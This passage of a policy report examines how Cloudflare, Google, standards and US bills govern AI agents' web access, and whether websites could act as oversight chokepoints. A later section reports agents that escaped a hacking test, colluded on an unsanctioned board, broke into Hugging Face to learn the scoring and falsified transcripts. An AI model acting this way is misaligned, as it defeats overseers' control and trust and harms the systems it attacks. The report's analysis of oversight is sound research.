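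Lee and Elmore also want to stop answering every suspicious program with a 403, because a consistent refusal helps its developer work out the rule. Cloudflare planned new responses for late 2026, including one that randomly blocks, tests or admits the program and another that feeds it fake content, such as false prices or stock levels. Fake content might spoil a competitor's price survey, but it is risky if the program is really a customer's agent. A traveller whose agent receives a false fare may book a worse flight and never find out, whereas a 403 would show them that something went wrong.

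### Cloudflare's share of the web

The larger a CDN is, the more sites are affected when it refuses an agent, and Cloudflare is much larger than its rivals. It served 23.9% of all websites on 16 July 2026, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). A later count in W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare* puts its share at 24.7%. Cloudflare's share was 20.9% on 30 December 2025. On that date Amazon's CloudFront had 1.6%, Fastly 0.9% and Akamai 0.8%, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of reverse proxy services* (2025). A reverse proxy is a server, such as a CDN's, that receives traffic on a site's behalf.

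W3Techs also publishes a much higher figure for Cloudflare, 83.9% in July, which is easy to misread because it covers only sites with a reverse proxy that W3Techs could identify. *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025) states that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare for bot detection. That can't be right, since about three quarters of websites used none of the reverse proxies that W3Techs monitors.

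Neither number measures Cloudflare's power very well. W3Techs counts a dormant blog and a busy shop equally, and an owner may use Cloudflare for speed without setting any rules for bots. Large sites also have more alternatives. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked sites, Cloudflare's share of known reverse proxies falls to 60.5%. Still, an operator that Cloudflare turns away could have trouble accessing up to a quarter of the web, and no other CDN has comparable reach.

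### Getting onto the list

Cloudflare calls a bot "Verified" if it identifies itself honestly and behaves well, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. The bot can prove its identity with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses, or reverse DNS, a lookup that shows which domain an address belongs to. Good behaviour includes obeying robots.txt and sending requests at a reasonable rate. Since July 2026, the agents that Cloudflare used to list separately as "signed agents" have counted as Verified too.

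The process now runs mostly without staff, because the number of new bots that operators submit each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023:

1. The operator fills in a form stating what the bot does, how it uses pages and who directs it.
2. Software checks whether BotBase already has the bot, whether its user-agent pattern overlaps with another bot's, and whether its proof of identity works.
3. If everything passes, Cloudflare can list the bot at once. Otherwise, the case goes to an employee with the problem marked.

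The checks that Laxman names concern a bot's identity. Cloudflare assesses the bot's conduct later by watching its traffic, and a bot that misbehaves can lose its status.

An agent that many people use, such as a cloud browser, gets the label "Intermediary". Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that forwards information about the end user, so that a site could apply its rules to that person.

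Verification does not guarantee entry, but an unverified bot stays blocked by default, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). Cloudflare's list of verified bots gives robots.txt some force it otherwise lacks, because a bot that ignores the file risks losing its verified status across the whole network. Cloudflare can also remove an AI crawler from the list for ignoring a Crawl-delay line, which RFC 9309 does not define.

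Operators have limited ways to appeal. Laxman writes that a rejected operator sees the reason in the dashboard, with steps for fixing the problem, and can resubmit. The current version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says instead that the dashboard does not show the reason, and it directs operators to Cloudflare Support, so one of the two is presumably out of date. Neither mentions an outside reviewer or a deadline for a decision. An operator can also ask individual site owners to admit its bot, but this is impractical for an agent that visits thousands of shops. Laxman describes a better channel for such requests as a longer-term goal.

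### Cloudflare as both gatekeeper and seller

Cloudflare also sells services to the operators whose bots it judges. It rents out browsers and has built a new one for agents, called Kitesurf, so Browserbase has to satisfy a competitor to keep its place on the list. Cloudflare also sells search for agents and measures how visible a brand is to AI models. For site owners, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promotes tools to see agents, decide which to admit and charge them.

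Hogg and Hwang worry that Cloudflare could block a promising new crawler because it competes with a Cloudflare partner. They give no example of this happening, and Cloudflare scores its own rented browsers as bots, which is some evidence against it. But they are right that outsiders can't easily check. Laxman reports how fast submissions have grown, but not how many Cloudflare rejected or why.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signing requests is the right approach but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company the arbiter. The distinction is fair, because the draft standard lets any site fetch any operator's key and check its signature. Rijo notes that on Cloudflare's network, an operator must also register its key directory with the company before its traffic counts as verified.

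Cloudflare sees so much traffic that its data is valuable in itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare declares content independence* (2025) suggested that the company could sell site owners information about crawlers and AI companies information about which content is most valuable. PPC Land reports that a year later Cloudflare began a pilot that gives OpenAI signals from its network. If the signals help OpenAI crawl more efficiently, smaller AI companies without them will be at a disadvantage.

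Galilee and colleagues reply for Cloudflare that its services use open standards, that site owners can choose other suppliers, and that its own products get no privileged access. They also warn of a future in which a handful of companies control discovery, identity and payments. Open standards make it easier for site owners to leave Cloudflare, but they don't help an agent operator much, because the operator has to deal with whichever CDN the site picked.

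Hogg and Hwang would prefer open standards, written by many parties, for stating preferences. Progress on those standards was slow after they wrote, and somebody still has to enforce the preferences. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of becoming a toll booth for public information. Bright Data has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells web data and loses business when sites block its collection.

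AI companies can also become gatekeepers. Sine (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* that when agents choose products and make purchases, a few platforms could decide which businesses customers ever see. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and hosting to small businesses. For those businesses, AI platforms are probably a more serious threat than Cloudflare. A bookshop can leave Cloudflare in an afternoon, but if most of its customers shop through Muse, it would struggle without Muse's recommendations.

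### Google's several roles

Google runs the dominant search crawler, makes the Chrome browser and operates agents. Its employees also helped write the drafts for signed requests and anonymous tokens. Its decisions in one role affect the others. For example, Rijo reports that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and advises sites to keep address checks as their main method. A site that required signatures today would block some of Google's traffic, so most sites will probably wait to require them.

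Chrome gives Google influence over local agents too. Google could update the browser so that any agent working inside it identifies itself as an agent. That would make local agents more visible than any standard a small company could propose. But Gemini is one of those agents, and more sites would block it if it identified itself.

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI features, so a publisher that blocks it to keep its articles out of AI answers also disappears from search. In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allowed the CMA to impose rules on the company's conduct. It did so on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI, both inside search and in products such as Gemini. These controls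 must cover training and fine-tuning a model and grounding its answers in a page. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to exclude individual pages. Google may not use its ranking signals to punish publishers that opt out.

According to the CMA, Google has nine months to make all the changes and must report on its compliance every six months in the first year. The requirement concerns AI output shown to people in the UK, but *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide.

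Some publishers wanted a stronger remedy that would require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then block the AI crawler on its own server and check its log to confirm that the block had worked. Google called this an extreme structural remedy. The CMA accepted that it could be equally effective but judged it too expensive. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, and if Google had to crawl the web twice, even a small extra load on each site would add up.

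The CMA's solution amounts to a preference signal backed by a regulator. A publisher still can't see what Google does with a page after Googlebot fetches it, but Google now has a legal duty to respect the publisher's choice. Cloudflare would gain if Google used separate crawlers for search and AI, since it can block or charge an AI crawler that sites don't need for search. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, has criticised Google for combining them, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. PPC Land reports that Google's John Mueller dismissed Cloudflare's Content Signals as having no effect on any crawler.

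The CMA says the requirement will also apply to the changes Google announced for search in May 2026, which include AI agents. But the CMA's rules cover what Google does with publishers' content. They don't require agents to identify themselves to shops, or require shops to give agents access.

### The precedent of email

Anyone could put a false sender address on an email, just as anyone can fake a user-agent string. Engineers developed three standards to address this, and two of them have rough parallels for agents.

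| Email | What it does | Nearest counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Lists the servers that may send a domain's mail | A published list of IP addresses |
| DKIM | Signs each message with a key, and the domain publishes the matching public key | Web Bot Auth |
| DMARC | Lets a domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail in its name that fails these checks | None yet |
| A mailbox provider's spam filter | Decides whether a message reaches the inbox | The bot rules of a site or its CDN |

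These standards made it harder to impersonate a bank, but a spammer could register a new domain and pass every check. Mailbox providers therefore kept judging senders by reputation, using evidence such as how often people marked their messages as spam. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards and keep complaints low. Small organisations that set everything up correctly can still find their mail in the spam folder, and many pay an established company to send it for them.

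This history supports two predictions about agents. A valid signature won't be enough to get an agent into a site, because somebody will still judge the agent's reputation. And a few large gatekeepers could eventually make signing compulsory for operators without a change in the law. Small operators might then rent browsers from companies that sites already trust, much as small senders rent mail servers. Compulsory signing could take a long time to arrive, since SPF and DKIM were well over fifteen years old when Gmail and Yahoo required them for bulk mail.

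The comparison with email is weakest for visitors that don't sign. Mail servers add DKIM signatures automatically. Once most senders sign, spammers have little legitimate unsigned mail to hide among, and a provider can refuse whatever is unsigned. Web browsers don't sign requests. If an airline's website gets 100,000 visits a day and 1,000 come from agents, refusing every unsigned request would block 99,000 visits from people, so an agent that doesn't sign can hide among them.

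Mailbox providers and CDNs also work for different parties. A mailbox provider filters mail for the recipient, who can check the spam folder and retrieve a message. A CDN filters visitors for the site, and the agent's user, who wants the agent to get through, has no such folder to check and cannot overrule the filter.

On the other hand, anyone emailing a Gmail address has to meet Google's requirements, whereas an agent that one bookshop refuses can buy the book from another. The agent can't switch sites this way when the task involves an account the user already has. For example, no other bank can pay a bill from the user's existing bank account.

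## Could site-side controls serve as oversight chokepoints?

A bank that refuses an agent protects itself and its customers. Some AI governance researchers hope that websites acting together could also stop an agent that is causing harm in many places, even when its operator can't or won't. Websites would then be an oversight chokepoint, a point that agents must pass to act, where someone can recognise them and has the power, authority and motive to refuse them for safety reasons.

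### Four tests

That definition contains four tests:

- Coverage: does an agent have to pass this point to do the harm?
- Recognition: can the people who run the control tell that a visitor is an agent, and which one?
- Power to refuse: can they stop it?
- Motive and mandate: do they have a reason to refuse an agent because it is dangerous, and the authority to decide that?

| Control | Coverage | Recognition | Power to refuse | Motive and mandate |
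|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and manifests | Programs that read the file | None | None | Mostly protecting content |
| Web Bot Auth | Operators that sign | The operator, but not the user | Only if the site or CDN acts on the signature | Depends on the site or CDN |
| Delegation credentials | Tasks inside accounts, at sites that require one | The user and the agent | Strong at that site | Strong at a bank, weaker at a shop |
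| Rate limits and detection | Every visitor to the site | Poor for local agents | Strong once the site notices the agent | Mostly preventing overload, fraud and copying |
| Anonymous tokens | Sites that require them | None, by design | Can cut off a visitor without naming it | Limiting abuse at that site |
| Payment gates | Pages and services with a price | A wallet or a billing account | Strong against visitors that don't pay | Income, which favours admitting agents |
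| Contract and computer-access law | Operators and users that a court can reach | Needs a name first | Usually slow, and after the harm | Mostly the owner's interests |

No control passes all four tests. Better technology could improve recognition, but it wouldn't change the results in the last column. Suppose an agent buys 50 prepaid phones for a telephone scam, pays in full and follows every rule on the shop's website. The shop profits from the sale and has no duty to ask what the phones are for. Banks come closest to passing the fourth test, because the law already requires them to know who their customers are.

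### The case for using websites

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who led *IDs for AI Systems*, also led two papers arguing for this kind of oversight. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes websites and other services as "distributed enforcement mechanisms". A bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from an operator it trusts. If enough services did the same, operators would have a reason to adopt identifiers even if no law required them.

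Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the idea to road safety, which relies on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. Developers can train an agent to behave well, and limiting what it can interact with reduces the damage if that training fails.

Shared identifiers would connect an agent's actions at different sites, which OAuth tokens can't do because each one works at a single service. The infrastructure paper likens an identifier to a licence plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name private and release it when someone needs it for, say, legal action.

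Sites could also report harm that an operator never sees. If an agent passes a malicious instruction to another company's agent, the first agent's operator doesn't see what the second agent does next. When an agent runs on its user's computer, there may be no company monitoring it, so reports from the sites it visits could be the only warning.

A certificate shared across sites could show that a person regularly reviews an agent's actions. If the reviews stopped, the issuer could revoke the certificate, and every site that checked it would find out. A site could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a worm made of text began spreading from one language model to the next, the site could close that entrance and keep serving people.

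Finally, sites hold records that the developer doesn't control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build agents to record their own activities in detail, which in some ways makes them easier to follow than human agents. But the company whose agent is under investigation usually holds those records. The visibility paper suggests that services also keep logs, which investigators could compare with the company's.

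### What exists so far

By December 2026, companies had built parts of several of these proposals.

| Proposal | Nearest thing available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Link an agent to someone accountable | Web Bot Auth signatures | The user's identity, and proof of who owns the operator's domain |
| Certify an agent's properties | Cloudflare's Verified status | Evidence about the agent's safety, from an issuer that sells nothing to either side |
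| Give an agent one ID across sites | cloudflare.pay addresses | A way to stop a harmful agent from leaving the ID out |
| Separate agents from people | Schwab's server for AI models | Similar entrances at most other sites |
| Share incident reports | Complaints to each operator | A common system, and someone with a duty to respond |
| Undo an agent's actions | Card chargebacks | An equivalent for stablecoin payments and for most other actions |

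Companies have made more progress on identifying agents than on responding when one does harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as "less mature". Identification sells better because it helps shops admit customers, whereas an incident report mostly helps other companies and may embarrass the one that files it.

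### One agent and 200 sites

Suppose a fraudster tells a cloud-hosted agent to open an account at each of 200 payment apps. The agent opens one every three minutes, loads each with $900 from a stolen card, and sends the money to the same bank account. The job takes ten hours and moves $180,000.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| One of the payment apps | One new customer, $900 in and $900 out |
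| A CDN with Cloudflare's share of the web | About 50 of the sign-ups, if it can link them |
| The bank that receives the money | 200 deposits, but perhaps no sign of an agent |
| The agent's operator | All 200 sign-ups |
| A service that collects agent IDs from every app | All 200 sign-ups, under one ID |

No single app has much reason to be suspicious. The shared service could raise an alarm after ten sign-ups under one ID in an hour. This agent would reach that limit in 30 minutes, by which time $9,000 would be gone. But the ID would have to identify the user as well as the session. Otherwise, the fraudster could avoid the alarm by starting a new chat, with a new ID, after every nine accounts.

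Financial regulators already combine records this way. The visibility paper gives the example of the US regulator for futures trading, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size to add up their positions across accounts and brokers. The threshold keeps small traders out of the system.

Now suppose there is no alarm, and the first cardholder complains after two hours. By then the agent has opened 40 accounts and moved $36,000. How much more it takes depends on how quickly the news reaches the other 160 apps.

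| Response to the complaint | Expected further accounts | Expected further loss |
|---|---|---|
| One app blocks the agent and tells nobody | 160 | $144,000 |
| The operator withdraws its signing key, but apps keep their stored copies for a day | About 133 | About $120,000 |
| Apps download a shared list of revoked agents every hour | About 10 | About $9,000 |
| Apps check the list at every sign-up | 0 | $0 |
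| The operator stops the agent on its own servers | 0 | $0 |

The middle rows assume that the apps refresh their copies at different times. With hourly updates, an app that the agent reaches half an hour after the revocation has a 50% chance of still holding the old list. The agent would normally open 20 accounts in that hour, so it would still open about ten. The second row also assumes that every app already has the operator's key from serving the operator's other customers. Withdrawing that key would eventually lock out all those customers as well.

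Checking the list at every sign-up works best, but it lets whoever runs the list learn which agents visit which sites. If the list goes offline, each app must either refuse every agent or admit agents it can't check.

Revocation also doesn't affect the 40 existing accounts. The agent may still be logged in to them with cookies that the apps issued, so each app has to check for revoked agents again before later transfers. A false report would also spread as fast as a true one. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could write convincing false reports in large numbers, so the service would need to verify who is reporting and quickly restore any agent it cut off by mistake.

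In this example, the operator can do everything the shared list can, and sooner. The list matters more if the operator is slow, dishonest or unaware of the fraud, or if there is no operator.

### Agents that sites wouldn't catch

A local agent that runs an open model has no operator to stop it, so site-side oversight would add the most there. But sites are also worst at recognising local agents. The fraudster could run the agent on a laptop, leave out the ID and let each app treat it as a person. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both papers. The visibility paper suggests proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but notes that agents might forge or steal identity documents.

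Stolen accounts and credentials cause a similar problem, because the site sees a customer or an agent that it already trusts.

Some harmful activity never reaches a cooperating site. An agent can write malicious software on its own machine or exchange messages with other agents over a private channel. Even an agent that needs a website may need only one. If 190 of 200 payment apps refuse agents, a fraudster who wants to use an agent on all 200 loses 95% of the opportunities, but an agent that needs a single account to receive money can still choose from the other ten. Refusals work best when no other site will do, such as when the agent is trying to reach a particular person's savings.

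Agents can also break in, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had entered part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, then studied the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

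Computer-access law is the only control in the first table that was written with break-ins in mind, and it usually takes effect after the harm. Hugging Face had good reason to refuse the agents, but they exploited flaws in its systems and didn't need its permission. Requiring agents to register before entry would not have helped either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that was never intended for release. A company has little reason to register an agent for public websites if it doesn't expect the agent to leave the laboratory.

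The incident does strengthen the case for records that the developer doesn't control. The agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the unexplained redactions did not affect its conclusions. An agent can't rewrite a victim's server log without also breaking into that server, although the log can't show why the agent acted.

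More records would not be enough on their own. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and its staff had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Websites also cannot let outside investigators interview staff or run the models involved, two things METR wants them to be able to do, according to The Decoder.

### Surveillance, exclusion and private power

If agents run most of a person's errands, records of the agents' activity would reveal much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposals in the visibility paper, and warn that governments or companies could use the records for unjustified surveillance. They suggest giving each party only the information it needs. Summary statistics may be enough for some purposes, while access to records that identify a person could require a compelling reason, an independent party's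 approval or both. Regulators might still need identifiable records to oversee some high-risk or high-volume activities.

The objection is strong against a system that logs every page an agent reads, but weaker for opening a payment account, where customers have usually had to give a name anyway. The visibility paper suggests limiting the system to a few dangerous activities, such as using scientific services that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. That would avoid much of the surveillance.

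Small operators could suffer if sites admitted only agents from approved companies. The visibility paper gives the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a language the approved companies serve badly. Free, automatic identifiers would help, but fraudsters could get them just as easily, and an agent could replace any identifier that a site revoked. Making identifiers expensive or hard to get would keep out hobbyists along with fraudsters. No design avoids this trade-off completely, which is another reason to require identifiers only where the possible harm is large.

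The third objection is that private firms would make decisions that belong to the public. A CDN can already keep an agent off a large part of the web, with no outside appeal. Certifiers can also do their job badly. The infrastructure paper gives the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified.

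A public regulator could set the criteria and hear appeals. That would address the complaint about private power but strengthen the first objection, since a government would have easier access to the records.

### Developers, computing power and payments

Websites are only one place to stop an agent.

| Who could act | What they can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or operator | An agent on its own servers, on every site at once | Agents that other people run, and failures of its own safeguards |
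| A provider of computing power | Very large deployments | Agents on private machines, and harm that needs little computing |
| A bank or payment company | Transfers, sometimes before the money leaves | Harm that involves no payment, and payments outside the banking system |
| A website or CDN | Actions on its own pages | Agents it can't recognise, and actions elsewhere |

The operator is best placed to stop the 200-account fraud, because it can see the whole task and end it. But the attack on Hugging Face shows why nobody should rely on the operator alone. It went ahead even though OpenAI had access to its agents' actions and reasoning.

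Businesses usually rent computing power, mostly from a handful of dominant providers, and a deployment of thousands of agents uses enough of it for the provider to notice. The visibility paper proposes that these providers ask large customers to prove that they monitor their agents. This wouldn't catch the fraudster, whose single agent needs very little computing power.

Payment companies pass the four tests better than most websites do, at least for financial harm. The stolen money has to pass through them, they can freeze an account, and they are legally required to look for crime. They don't need to know whether a person or an agent sent the money. In the example, the receiving bank could stop the fraud after a few dozen deposits without using agent IDs.

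Websites therefore make more sense as a backup defence than as the main one. They can act when an operator fails, and they can report harm that involves no payment, such as an agent harassing people on a forum.

### Bills that would make agents identify themselves

No US federal law requires an agent to identify itself to websites in general. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which is a different duty from identifying an agent to a web server. Three American bills from 2026 go further.

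| | New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Federal AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed by the legislature on 5 June, unsigned on 13 October | Introduced in the House in July and the Senate in November | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July |
| Where it applies | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website or online service | Certain large platforms |
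| What the visitor discloses | Its software, version, company and purposes | Its identity and purpose | Its registration and its user's authorisation |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Up to $53,000 for each violation | Loss of registration, and civil penalties |

The New York bill's definition of a crawler includes AI agents, according to ZwillGen. The text published by the New York State Senate requires disclosure of every possible use of the content. News organisations could also obtain subpoenas to make internet providers identify a suspected violator before any lawsuit. That would help with attribution, although ZwillGen notes that the bill doesn't seem to restrict what news organisations do with the name.

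The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) also defines "bot" to include AI agents. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot in a way that is likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It separately prohibits intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not the site is harmed. This second prohibition could well cover a local agent that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

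The bill would be a weak basis for safety oversight. It calls for an accurate user-agent string, which anyone can forge, and doesn't require a signature. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that would enforce the bill, couldn't use it to mandate a better format because the bill doesn't authorise the agency to write regulations. The bill also doesn't provide for shared revocation or incident reports.

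Supporters of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act have aims other than oversight. Representative Laurel Lee, who introduced the House version, lists news and magazine publishers, their trade association and Reddit as its backers. The News/Media Alliance says in its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* that the bill would help publishers block bots and control their content. According to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026), 131 organisations supported the Senate version.

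Writing for EFF in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) object that unmasking every bot would hurt legitimate users. In *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, Brown (2026) gives examples of people who may need to stay hidden, such as researchers testing whether a shop charges some customers more. Brown also notes that the bill would not outlaw every unidentified bot, because the first prohibition applies only where harm is likely. Researchers would still risk violating the second prohibition if their tools used generative AI and imitated ordinary shoppers.

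The AI AGENT Act comes closer to creating a chokepoint, although Tech Policy Press describes it as an e-commerce consumer-protection measure. Large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. In return, the agents' providers would register with the FTC, keep auditable records and act in their users' interests. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and Senator Mark Warner (2026), who wrote the bill, wants the register to let regulators "quickly curtail" harmful products. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying agents and revoking a user's permission. Platforms would have to report any refusal of an agent to the FTC, which could review it.

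This would provide the public mandate that other site-side controls lack. It would also give operators a reason to identify their agents, since a platform couldn't reject a registered agent just because it competed with the platform's own. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. An operator that lost its registration could therefore keep running its agent by moving it onto customers' laptops.
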